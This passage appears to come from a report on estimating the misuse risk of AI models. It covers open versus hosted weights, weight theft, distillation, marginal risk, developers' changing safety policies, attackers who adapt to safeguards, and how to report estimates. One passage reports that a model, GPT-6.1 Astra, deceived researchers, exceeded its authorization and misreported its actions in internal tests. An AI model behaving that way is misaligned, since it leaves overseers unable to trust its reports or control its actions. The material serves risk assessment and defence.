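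In the invented fraud example, public hosted access causes $12.5 million of extra harm a year and open weights cause $35 million. If the filters on the hosted model fail completely for a month and the developer then repairs them, the failure adds about $1.9 million. Releasing the weights adds $22.5 million a year compared with hosted access, until potential victims improve their defences or fraudsters move on to something better. A developer can start with hosted access and release the weights later, but it can't recall weights it has already released.

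Weight theft is a release that the developer did not choose. A government that steals a model for its own hackers will probably keep it to itself, so few people gain access, though they may be highly skilled. If a criminal steals a model and posts it online, the result is an open release. The developer may not announce a theft promptly, or even know about it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that during Astra's development, OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights, isolated its test environments, and restricted network access. These measures should make theft harder, but the announcement doesn't include a probability of theft. An assessor can still use tests of the version most likely to be stolen to estimate the harm a theft would cause, and report the probability separately, with low confidence.

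Even if a model's weights stay secure, others can also copy part of its ability through distillation, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that whoever trains the copy may release it without adequate safeguards. An assessor who assumes that a hosted-only model's abilities stay on the developer's servers will therefore miss some of the risk.

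### Marginal risk and the lag of open models

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. To calculate it, the assessor replaces p₀, the chance of success without the model, with the chance of success using the best alternative that is already available:

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p_alternative) × D

Anthropic used this kind of comparison to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. It reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took no capability away from attackers on those tasks. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked. Anthropic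 maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

This reasoning is sound for a single release. If a fraudster can already download a model that gives him a 3% chance of success, refusing to release an equally useful model protects nobody. But the alternative has to be one he can use. Comparing an open-weight model with a hosted model stripped of its safeguards sets p_alternative too high, because most misusers only have access to the safeguarded version, and its developer can suspend that access. The assessor also has to elicit both models' capabilities equally well, which OpenAI did not do when it fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models it was compared with.

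If open models are some months behind the best closed ones, a developer that releases its best model's weights gives misusers that model's capabilities months early. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is between six months and a year, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeats this estimate. If an equally capable open model would have arrived nine months later anyway in the fraud example, the release adds about $26 million in total (nine months at $35 million a year) instead of $35 million every year.

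This calculation depends on an average that may not apply to the misuse in question. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open model from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5, then about four months old, on many reasoning benchmarks. Neither that result nor the average shows how far open models trail at planning a cyberattack or correcting a laboratory protocol. Citing a short lag as a reason to release weights is also somewhat circular, since the lag is short partly because developers keep releasing weights.

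### How small steps add up

Suppose eight developers release open models one after another, and each model raises the fraudsters' chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point over the last. With 100 fraudsters and $10 million per success, each release has a marginal risk of $2.5 million a year. If a regulator objects only to releases that add more than $3 million, all eight pass. But together they raise the chance of success from 1% to 3% and add $20 million a year in harm.

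The arithmetic is unavoidable, because the steps always add up to the whole distance:

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p₈ − p₇) = p₈ − p₀

where p₀ is the chance before the first release and p₈ the chance after the eighth. (The numbers here refer to successive releases.) Each developer can say truthfully that its own model changed little. Zhang also reports that analysts often struggle to agree on a shared baseline, and a developer that may choose its own can always pick the most recent dangerous model.

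An assessor can report two figures for the model's risk, each relative to a different baseline. Using the best alternative available today as the baseline helps in deciding whether to block this release. Using a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a stated date in 2024, shows how far the whole series of releases has changed the risk. A regulator may reasonably decide that the latest release is not worth blocking but that the total change still calls for other action, such as strengthening the victims' defences.

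### Clauses that respond to rivals

Marginal risk also appears in developers' own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

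These conditions make the clause much narrower than a general right to match competitors. But OpenAI makes the judgements itself, and if its model is more capable than a rival's, it could do as much harm or more despite stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards collectively over time.

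The main difficulty for an assessor is that a rival's release can change both the baseline and the developer's conduct. Suppose that 100 fraudsters each have a 1% chance of success unaided and a 1.5% chance with the developer's safeguarded model. Total losses are $15 million a year, of which the model's marginal contribution is $5 million. A rival then releases an open model that gives fraudsters a 2.5% chance, and the developer loosens its own safeguards until its model gives them 3%. Total losses double to $30 million, but the marginal contribution is still $5 million because the success rates with and without the developer's model have both risen by 1.5 percentage points. An assessor who reported only the marginal figure would therefore miss the increase in total losses.

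### Forecasting what the developer will do

A forecast of the developer's choices naturally starts with its written policy, but policies are often too vague to show what a developer will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the twelve frameworks it examined a median score of 18%. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and the largest developers could easily afford the fine.

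Developers can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, scored highest of the twelve, at 34%. An earlier version pledged that Anthropic would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would achieve little if others carried on. But anyone who used the old pledge to predict a pause was relying on a commitment the company could withdraw. Predicting a pause under the new policy also requires predicting how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic will be.

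In August 2026, OpenAI said it was also rewriting its framework now that its models were approaching the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules may be stricter, but until they appear, the old text is weak evidence of how OpenAI will treat its most capable models, for which the framework matters most.

Past conduct is often a better guide. In the twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic gave up the hidden limits, suspended the model, brought it back with a new classifier, narrowed the biology filter and replaced the model with Fable 5.1, an average of one change about every 17 days. This is a small sample from one unusually eventful summer, so assessors should not treat that rate as a constant, but it suggests that an estimate which assumes a fixed configuration for a year will be wrong.

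Some of these changes were easy to predict. At launch, Anthropic said it hoped to narrow its safeguards "as soon as possible". On 7 August it updated the biology filter, which cut fallbacks on biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked because a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A forecaster in June should have given a probability above 90% that Anthropic would loosen this filter within the year.

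In September, Anthropic went further with Fable 5.1, allowing the public to use it to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. A way of getting Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities had contributed to that model's suspension in June. Partly because finding vulnerabilities is now allowed, Anthropic expects its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often. The assessor therefore cannot attribute the whole reduction to a more accurate filter.

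Commercial pressure helps predict which safeguards will loosen. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. It had launched Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep all traffic for 30 days to detect misuse. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers use both models without retention until a new monitoring system was ready. Paying customers ask a developer to change a filter that blocks their work or a rule that stores their data. They rarely notice how well the developer encrypts its weights, so they put less pressure on that safeguard.

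Developers sometimes resist commercial pressure. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what it had done.

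OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about seven weeks later, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An assessor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI will delay a product when a test goes badly, and that a successor will soon follow. The episode is weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI was worried about the model's own conduct and might have decided differently about an obedient model that was useful to criminals.

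### Changes that void an estimate

Because an estimate applies only to its stated configuration, the assessor should list in advance the changes that would end its validity.

| Change | What the assessor has to redo |
|---|---|
| A new model version, even under the same name | Tests of the model and of its safeguards |
| A filter that permits more, or runs on fewer products | The chance of success with safeguards |
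| A different model answering blocked requests | The chance of success for blocked users |
| Shorter data retention or weaker monitoring | The estimated effect of detection and bans |
| A new group of users, or a programme with fewer filters | The number of people who try, and the risk of leaks |
| A new fine-tuning service | Both the number who try and their chance of success |
| Release or theft of the weights | Everything that relied on the developer's servers |
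| A published method that defeats the safeguards | The chance of success, until the developer blocks the method |
| A stronger open model from another developer | The marginal risk, but not the comparison with a fixed baseline |

A stricter filter does not belong on the list because, if the model and its users stay the same, the old estimate still holds as an upper limit. The developer can ask for a new test if it wants credit for the improvement. A rewritten safety policy changes only the forecast of which configuration the developer will choose, so the conditional estimates also still hold.

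Outsiders may not hear about some of these changes, because a developer can adjust a filter without announcing it and someone who steals the model has no reason to report it. The estimate therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes. For a product that changes as often as Fable 5 did, a date more than two or three months away would be hard to justify unless the developer has agreed to tell the assessor about every change on the list.

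## Modelling attackers who respond to safeguards

Safeguard tests usually measure what happens to people who keep trying to use the model in the same way. Some misusers will do something else once a filter blocks them, so a risk estimate that ignores this can be badly wrong even if every test result it uses is right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can use a model in two ways. Route A succeeds 20% of the time and route B 10%. Attackers have so far chosen A 80% of the time, so the chance that an attack succeeds is

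0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18

The developer then adds a safeguard that cuts A's success rate to 2%. If the assessor assumes that attackers will go on choosing A 80% of the time, the estimate becomes

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

By this estimate, the safeguard removes four-fifths of the risk. But an attacker who always takes the better route moves to B, so his chance falls only from 20% to 10%. The safeguard halves the risk from him, and the remaining risk is nearly three times the fixed estimate.

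The actual chance of success may well lie in between, since some attackers won't know about B or won't have the skills for it. If a share s of A's former users move to B and the rest carry on as before, the chance is 0.036 + 0.064s, or 0.068 if half move.

When attackers switch freely, all the benefit comes from cutting A from 20% to 10%. Cutting it further, to 2%, achieves nothing until the developer also reduces B. The fixed estimate still falls from 0.10 to 0.036 with that second cut, so an assessor who relies on it will credit the developer for strengthening its strongest filter.

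### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran into this problem in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. A presidential directive had called for such assessments every two years to guide biodefence spending. DHS ranked 28 biological agents (27 natural pathogens and one engineered strain of anthrax bacteria) by the harm terrorists might do with each.

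It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method with roots in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. The analyst draws an event tree, in which every branching point is an uncertain event and every branch has a probability. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that sequence of events, then multiplies the result by the harm at the end of the path. The sum of these products over all paths is the expected harm.

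The DHS tree had 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*. They ran from how often terrorists attempt an attack, through their choice of target and agent, to whether anyone detects the attack. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios. Experts supplied the probabilities. The tree treated a terrorist's choice of target as a random event, as a reactor study treats a valve failure.

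DHS had asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's committee, which reported in 2008, objected mainly to how the method treated terrorists' choices. A terrorist, unlike an earthquake, might move to another city because the first has strengthened its buildings. The committee held that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", so analysts should start with terrorists' intent and capability, as in an intelligence estimate, and work out what they would choose.

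The committee also objected that DHS had divided every result by the total, so that the risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, which hid the size of the risk. If a new defence halved the risk from every agent, the scaled figures would not change. The committee unanimously advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

Five members of the committee restated its case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aircraft as weapons, and multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because any single plot among thousands really is improbable,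 and an event tree adds up the probabilities of all the plots. The committee's better point is that the experts' probabilities are out of date as soon as the defender changes something the terrorists can see.

### The department's reply

DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a response to a draft of the report. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' objectives and decision-making, so the figures already allowed for an intelligent adversary. Committee member Stephen Pollock had defended this possibility at a 2007 meeting.

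That answer works only while the defences stay the same. A good analyst can judge what terrorists will probably do given today's defences. But to decide whether a proposed defence is worth buying, we need to know what terrorists would do once it was in place, so analysts would have to supply new probabilities for every proposal.

DHS also pointed out that a simpler analysis in the same 2006 report had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. This agreement suggests that the rankings did not depend much on the method, but it is not evidence that either method could predict how terrorists would respond to a change. DHS admitted one of the mathematical errors that the committee alleged, and said it had no effect on the scaled results.

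DHS's strongest argument was against two of the alternative models the committee proposed, which assumed that terrorists would choose whatever would do the most harm. Terrorists would have to know what that is, and DHS replied that even the US government, after a decade of work on such calculations, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS had even less information about those than about what terrorists do.

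### What the attacker can find out

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the department's general approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different in this respect from natural hazards or engineered systems. They considered expected harm a useful first indicator of the risk. Both sides had a stake in the argument. Ezell and one of his co-authors had written the technical note that DHS attached to its reply, and Gerald Brown, who answered them, had served on the committee.

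Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, accept that an analyst can put a probability on anything, but they object that an attacker acts on his own information and may gather more before he acts. In their main example, an attacker can attempt only one of two plots, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Both sides believe that plot A has a 30% chance of success and plot B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plot, which cuts the deaths from that plot to 100,000, or partly protect against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

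An analyst who stops there predicts that the attacker will choose B, and recommends defending only against B. Splitting the defences would save more lives here if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he tries A, which has a 30% chance of success. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 576,000.

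The best defence therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn. The table gives the expected deaths under three assumptions, worked out from Brown and Cox's figures. (An attacker who learns that both plots would work chooses A.)

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend only against B | Split the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
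| Whether each plot will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that means splitting the defences, which would lose at most 144,000 lives, whereas defending only against B could lose 342,000.

Brown and Cox conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plots, but their own numbers do not support this. An attacker who can research both attacks only when one of them will work, so the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. But every one of those attacks succeeds, while an attacker who had to guess would succeed only 60% of the time. Better information therefore makes an attack less likely but raises the overall chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

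Their examples also cover attackers who read the defender's analysis. If a defender ranks five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two because he expects strong defences there and the bottom two because they look too difficult, and so choose the middle one. An assessor who publishes a ranking of the ways to misuse a model could make that ranking wrong in the same way.

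Misusers of AI can quickly learn which models will answer them, because a refusal appears within seconds and asking risks little more than a ban. It is much harder for them to tell whether an answer is correct. A novice may therefore leave a capable model that refuses for a weaker one that gives confident but wrong answers.

### Defender, attacker, defender

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) treats terrorists as people who observe a country's weaknesses and adapt their plans. In its defender-attacker-defender model, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees at least some of it and chooses an attack, and the defender then responds with whatever the earlier investment paid for. The Research Council's committee, which Parnell chaired, had recommended a model with the same three levels.

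The analyst solves such a model backwards. Suppose the developer can implement only one of two packages against the same two routes. The first is the strong filter, which cuts A to 2% and leaves B at 10%. The second combines a weaker filter, which cuts A to 8%, with staff who watch for attacks in progress and stop 40% of those that would otherwise succeed on either route.

The analyst begins with the developer's response to an attack. If the developer buys the strong filter, it has no money left to respond. With the second package, its staff reduce the attacker's chance of success from 8% to 4.8% on A and from 10% to 6% on B.

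The attacker then chooses B under either package. His chance of success is 10% against the strong filter and 6% against the weaker filter and the staff. The developer should anticipate this and buy the second package.

An assessor who assumed that 80% of attackers would always choose A would recommend the opposite, because the chance of success would then be 3.6% with the strong filter and about 5% with the second package. Both calculations use the same test results for each filter, so the recommendation changes because of the assumption about attackers.

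Such models are better at comparing defences than at forecasting harm. The National Academies report describes its optimisation model as prescriptive, meant to show where to invest, and contrasts it with the descriptive model DHS had built. It is sensible to plan defences against an attacker who always makes the best choice, but real attackers make mistakes, so an assessor who treats the result as a forecast will tend to overstate the risk from the routes in the model.

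### What a blocked misuser can do next

When a model refuses a request, the attacker can try to get past the filter, as red-teamers do. They can also switch to another model, split up the task, wait for an open release, or give up. Each of these responses affects the estimate of misuse risk differently.

Attackers can switch to another model, which limits what any one developer's safeguards can achieve. A fraudster might have a 3% chance of success with a hosted model and a 2% chance with an open one. If he knows about the open model, a filter that cuts his chance with the hosted model to 1.5% will at best reduce his overall chance to 2%. That remaining risk counts towards the total but not towards the hosted model's marginal risk.

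A misuser who splits up a task may give the harmless-looking parts to the best hosted model and the rest to a weaker model that refuses less. This could give him a higher chance of success than using either model alone. An assessor who tests each model separately and takes the higher figure will miss this. The result for the helpful-only version of the stronger model is still a reasonable ceiling, unless the weaker model can do something the stronger one can't.

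Assessors can easily mistake waiting for deterrence. If attempts fall in the months after a developer tightens its filters, some attackers may have given up and others may be waiting for an equally capable open model. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only on days when his chance of success is above a threshold he has set. More patient attackers set higher thresholds, so they strike later and succeed more often. A delay still has value if potential victims use it to improve their defences, but the assessor should count it as a delay rather than as deterrence.

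Some terrorists have planned attacks for as long as an attacker might have to wait for an open model. Zhang cites a study of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which only 272 had usable information on timing. In the slowest quarter of those, planning took 286 days or more. (The text also gives an interquartile range that ends at about 95 days, which conflicts with this figure because the range should end where the slowest quarter begins.) The lag of open models, estimated at six months to a year, would therefore not deter everyone. The figures come from physical attacks, mostly planned before such models existed, and four-fifths of the cases lack usable timing data, so they show only that some attackers plan for a long time.

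The attackers who give up fraud when safeguards block them are mainly newcomers. A fraudster who was active before the model appeared will probably go back to his old methods, and the model then adds no harm in his case. Someone who took up fraud only because the model made it easy may stop altogether.

In the invented fraud example, with 100 established fraudsters and 50 newcomers, suppose the safeguards limit the chance of success to 1.5% and an open model offers 2%. The extra harm then depends heavily on what people do when the safeguards stop them.

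| Established fraudsters | Newcomers | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Persist with the safeguarded model | Persist with it too | $12.5 million |
| Move to the open model | Move to it too | $20 million |
| Move to the open model | Give up | $10 million |
| Persist with the safeguarded model | Give up | $5 million |
| Return to their old methods | Give up | none |

The fixed estimate of $12.5 million falls between the other figures, so allowing for adaptation can make safeguards look either better or worse. An assessor who models only attackers who find a cleverer route will leave out those who give up.

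### Which attackers can adapt

How misusers respond to safeguards depends on what they can do, so the assessor needs to describe the types of people who might misuse the model. Developers' published policies often do this poorly. Zhang reviewed twelve of them, as of April 2026, for descriptions of people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company Magic was unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used phrases such as "low-skilled actor" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe any such people.

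Zhang's alternative, developed in a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates an actor on six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money, and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, 29 in all. One example is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. Another is a gang of five criminals with good AI skills, rented infrastructure and more than $50,000, but little knowledge of their targets and only a few days.

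These profiles help to predict who can adapt. Calling both the researcher and the gang "moderately capable" would hide how they differ. The researcher has time to wait for an open model, but has little AI skill and might struggle to run one. The gang could run an open model tomorrow, but would not wait six months for a better one.

Mixing types together can even reverse the apparent order of two routes, as another of Brown and Cox's invented examples shows.

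| | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better for both groups, and A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that A is about four times as dangerous and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push attackers towards B, their success rate will roughly double.

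A developer could make this mistake with its own records. Misuse might succeed more often through its coding tool than through its chatbot because skilled people prefer the coding tool. If the developer restricted the tool, those people could switch to the chatbot and do just as well. But Brown and Cox do not explain why elite attackers would use B only 11 times if it works so well. If opportunities to use B are rare, few attackers could switch to it, and the defender's mistake would do less damage. The assessor needs to know why people chose a route as well as how often they succeeded.

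### Unknown aims and missing data

Zhang's six attributes all describe what an actor can do. The written profiles also mention motives (the researcher is ideologically committed and the gang wants money), but the ratings leave them out. Two groups with identical ratings could therefore respond to the same filter in opposite ways. A gang after money will probably move to whichever fraud pays best. Someone with a grudge against one company may keep attacking it at a 2% chance of success even when an easier target is available.

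Models of an intelligent attacker work best when attackers have a simple aim and make many attempts, as in fraud and much cybercrime. An assessor can check the model's predictions against what criminals did after earlier changes in defences. There is almost no such evidence for biological attacks. DHS warned that terrorist organizations' objectives are complex and hard to turn into a quantity that a model can maximise. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who disagreed with DHS, acknowledged that such attacks have been too rare to provide much data.

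Standard game theory also assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options and knows that the other knows them too. Adversarial risk analysis, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis, does not require this assumption. The assessor can instead assign probabilities to what attackers want and believe, and calculate their choices from those.

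In the two-route example, suppose the assessor thinks that 70% of attackers know about route B. With the filter on A, those attackers take B and succeed 10% of the time, while the other 30% stay with A and succeed 2% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 7.6%. If the developer then cuts B's success rate to 1%, everyone uses A because it now works more often, and the overall chance falls to 2%. The assessor can keep the estimate that 70% know about B and recalculate which route attackers choose.

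This partly reconciles the two sides of the 2008 dispute. The estimate still depends on expert judgement, as Ezell and colleagues thought it must, but the judgement is about what attackers know, which a new filter changes less than it changes what they do. An assessor with no evidence for the 70% should try other values. Without any such figure, the assessor can calculate the harm if no attacker switches routes and again if every attacker takes the best route. If both results support the same decision, a more detailed model of the attackers would add little because, as Brown and Cox point out, information that can't change a decision has no value for making it. Neither calculation covers routes that nobody has thought of.

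The assessor can also observe how people choose to attack. The National Academies report discusses exercises in which a red team plays the terrorists and tries to win, although it warns that these can become large and complicated. Red-teamers who test an AI safeguard usually have to attack a single assigned model. If they could choose among several hosted and open models, divide the task between them, or stop whenever it no longer seemed worth the effort, the assessor would learn what people do when a filter blocks them. Paid testers' choices would be only a rough guide to those of criminals, but they could reveal routes that the assessor had left out.

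## Combining the parts into an estimate and reporting it

Once an assessor has tested the model and its safeguards and considered how attackers will respond, combining the results takes only a little arithmetic. The estimate can still vary severalfold, depending on whom the safeguards stop and which releases the assessor includes. All figures in the following example are hypothetical.

### A worked example

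Suppose 1,000 people a year, 100 skilled and 900 unskilled, attempt a serious cybercrime such as locking a company's files and demanding a ransom. Without the model, 4 skilled and 6 unskilled people succeed. With the helpful-only model, 15 skilled and 35 unskilled people succeed. Total successes rise from 10 to 50, so without safeguards the model adds 40 a year.

The developer then adds safeguards that stop 90% of people from getting useful help. Anyone the safeguards stop has the same chance of success as they would without the model. If the safeguards stop people at random, a tenth of each group gets through and the model adds 4 successes. But skilled people are better at getting past filters. If the 100 people who get through are the 100 skilled ones, the safeguards still stop 90% of people, yet the model adds 11 successes.

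The gap widens if skilled criminals also do more damage. Suppose each skilled success costs the victim $5 million and each unskilled one $500,000. Without safeguards, the model adds $69.5 million of harm a year, and the skilled group causes $55 million of it. Safeguards that stop everyone except the skilled group prevent only about a fifth of the extra harm. An assessor therefore needs a separate effort curve for each group rather than a single block rate.

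The developer might later relax the filters so that half the unskilled people get through as well. That adds 14.5 successes to the 11, for a total of 25.5. If the developer releases the weights, or somebody steals and shares them, everyone gets through.

| Configuration | Who gets through | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | The 100 skilled people | 11 |
| Relaxed safeguards | The 100 skilled people and 450 of the unskilled | 25.5 |
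| Open or stolen weights | All 1,000 | 40 |

### Averaging over what the developer may do

Suppose the assessor gives strong safeguards a probability of 85%, relaxed safeguards 10%, and open or stolen weights 5%. The weighted estimate is

0.85 × 11 + 0.10 × 25.5 + 0.05 × 40 = 13.9

The average of 13.9 extra successes doesn't match any of the three configurations. A police force that prepared for 14 extra crimes would have a little spare capacity in the most likely case and far too little in the other two. The average is more useful to someone responsible for many models. A regulator overseeing 20 models like this one could expect about 278 extra crimes in total, and the actual number would probably be fairly close to that if the developers decided independently.

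So far the example has assumed that the same 1,000 people make an attempt regardless of what the developer does. Suppose open weights attract another 1,000, with the same mix of skills. They would succeed 50 times, and all 50 would be extra. Open weights then add 90 successes instead of 40, and the weighted estimate rises to 16.4. Open weights now account for more than a quarter of the total, despite having a probability of only 5%, and that share depends on a guess about how many people would take up crime.

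The calculation also assumes that each configuration lasts all year. If the developer relaxed the filters or lost the weights halfway through, the first six months would still have strong safeguards, and the estimate for the year would fall from 16.4 to 13.7. But that estimate excludes harm after the year ends. The developer could tighten the filters again in January, but the open weights would go on adding 90 successes a year. An assessor who reports a single year should therefore say which harms would continue after it.

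### What to publish

The assessor can publish the conditional estimates as a table like the one above, with 90 in place of 40 if the estimate includes newcomers. The probabilities should go in a separate list so that readers can substitute their own. For example, a reader who raises the probability of open or stolen weights to 15%, and lowers the probability of strong safeguards by the same amount, can calculate a new total of 24.3.

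Readers also need to know where each input came from. For the worked example, the list might look like this.

| Input | Figure | Who supplied it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who attempt the crime | 100 skilled, 900 unskilled | Assessor, from police and insurance records | Moderate |
| Successes without the model | 4 skilled, 6 unskilled | Assessor, from the same records | Moderate |
| Successes with the helpful-only model | 15 skilled, 35 unskilled | Assessor, testing a version the developer supplied | Low for the skilled group |
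| Who gets past the strong safeguards | Skilled people only | Developer's red team; the assessor read the results | Low |
| Who would get past relaxed safeguards | Skilled people and half the unskilled | Assessor's judgement, since no such filter exists yet | Low |
| Newcomers if the weights get out | 1,000 | Assessor's judgement | Very low |
| Probabilities for the next 12 months | 85%, 10% and 5% | Assessor, from the developer's policy and interviews | Low |

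The third column matters because even a careful assessor may be working with information that the developer chose. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to make this visible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper considers the two highest levels not yet feasible, so for now every external estimate rests partly on trust in the developer. Assessors should state in the report which inputs depend on that trust.

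They also recommend a standard structure for audit reports, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. In the worked example, a published method that defeated the strong safeguards would void the figure of 11 but not the figure for open weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* allows for a public version of the report that redacts details that could help criminals, while the full report goes to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public version can omit the method of attack and still give the condition attached to each figure and name who supplied the figure.

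### How wide the ranges should be

The decimal point in 13.9 suggests more precision than the inputs support. Suppose the 15% success rate for skilled people came from a test in which 3 of 20 succeeded. The 95% range for the true rate would then run from about 3% to 38%, and the 11 extra successes under strong safeguards could be anything from none to 34. This uncertainty is larger than any reasonable disagreement about the probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and it affects all three configurations.

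Multiplying the extreme values of several uncertain inputs overstates the uncertainty in the result if the errors are independent. Suppose an estimate is the product of three inputs, and the assessor thinks each could be up to three times too low or too high. Multiplying the three highest values gives a result 27 times the central one. Independent errors are unlikely to all be that large in the same direction, so a range that deserves the same confidence as the individual ranges needs a factor of only about seven, assuming the errors are symmetrical in ratio terms. But if the errors all come from the assessor's pessimism, they go together and 27 is the right factor.

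The usual tool for this is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution of results. In each run of their nine cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues drew all the inputs from the same expert's estimates. This kept a pessimist's estimates together and so preserved the correlation between that expert's errors.

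Their risk estimates depend heavily on who supplies the judgements. For one of the nine risk models, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies, they used a Delphi study in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight, language models simulated the experts. When the researchers used both groups on the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Errors like these compound, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each half the human figure, the total is an eighth of the human total. In some comparisons, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was more than ten times the increase calculated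 from the simulated experts' estimates.

In two of the scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges with AI than the baseline ranges they had been shown. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its mean, so the estimated harm fell even where nobody had argued for a large fall. The models also leave out improvements in victims' defences, and Murray and colleagues doubt that experts can intuitively account for rare catastrophes when estimating an average.

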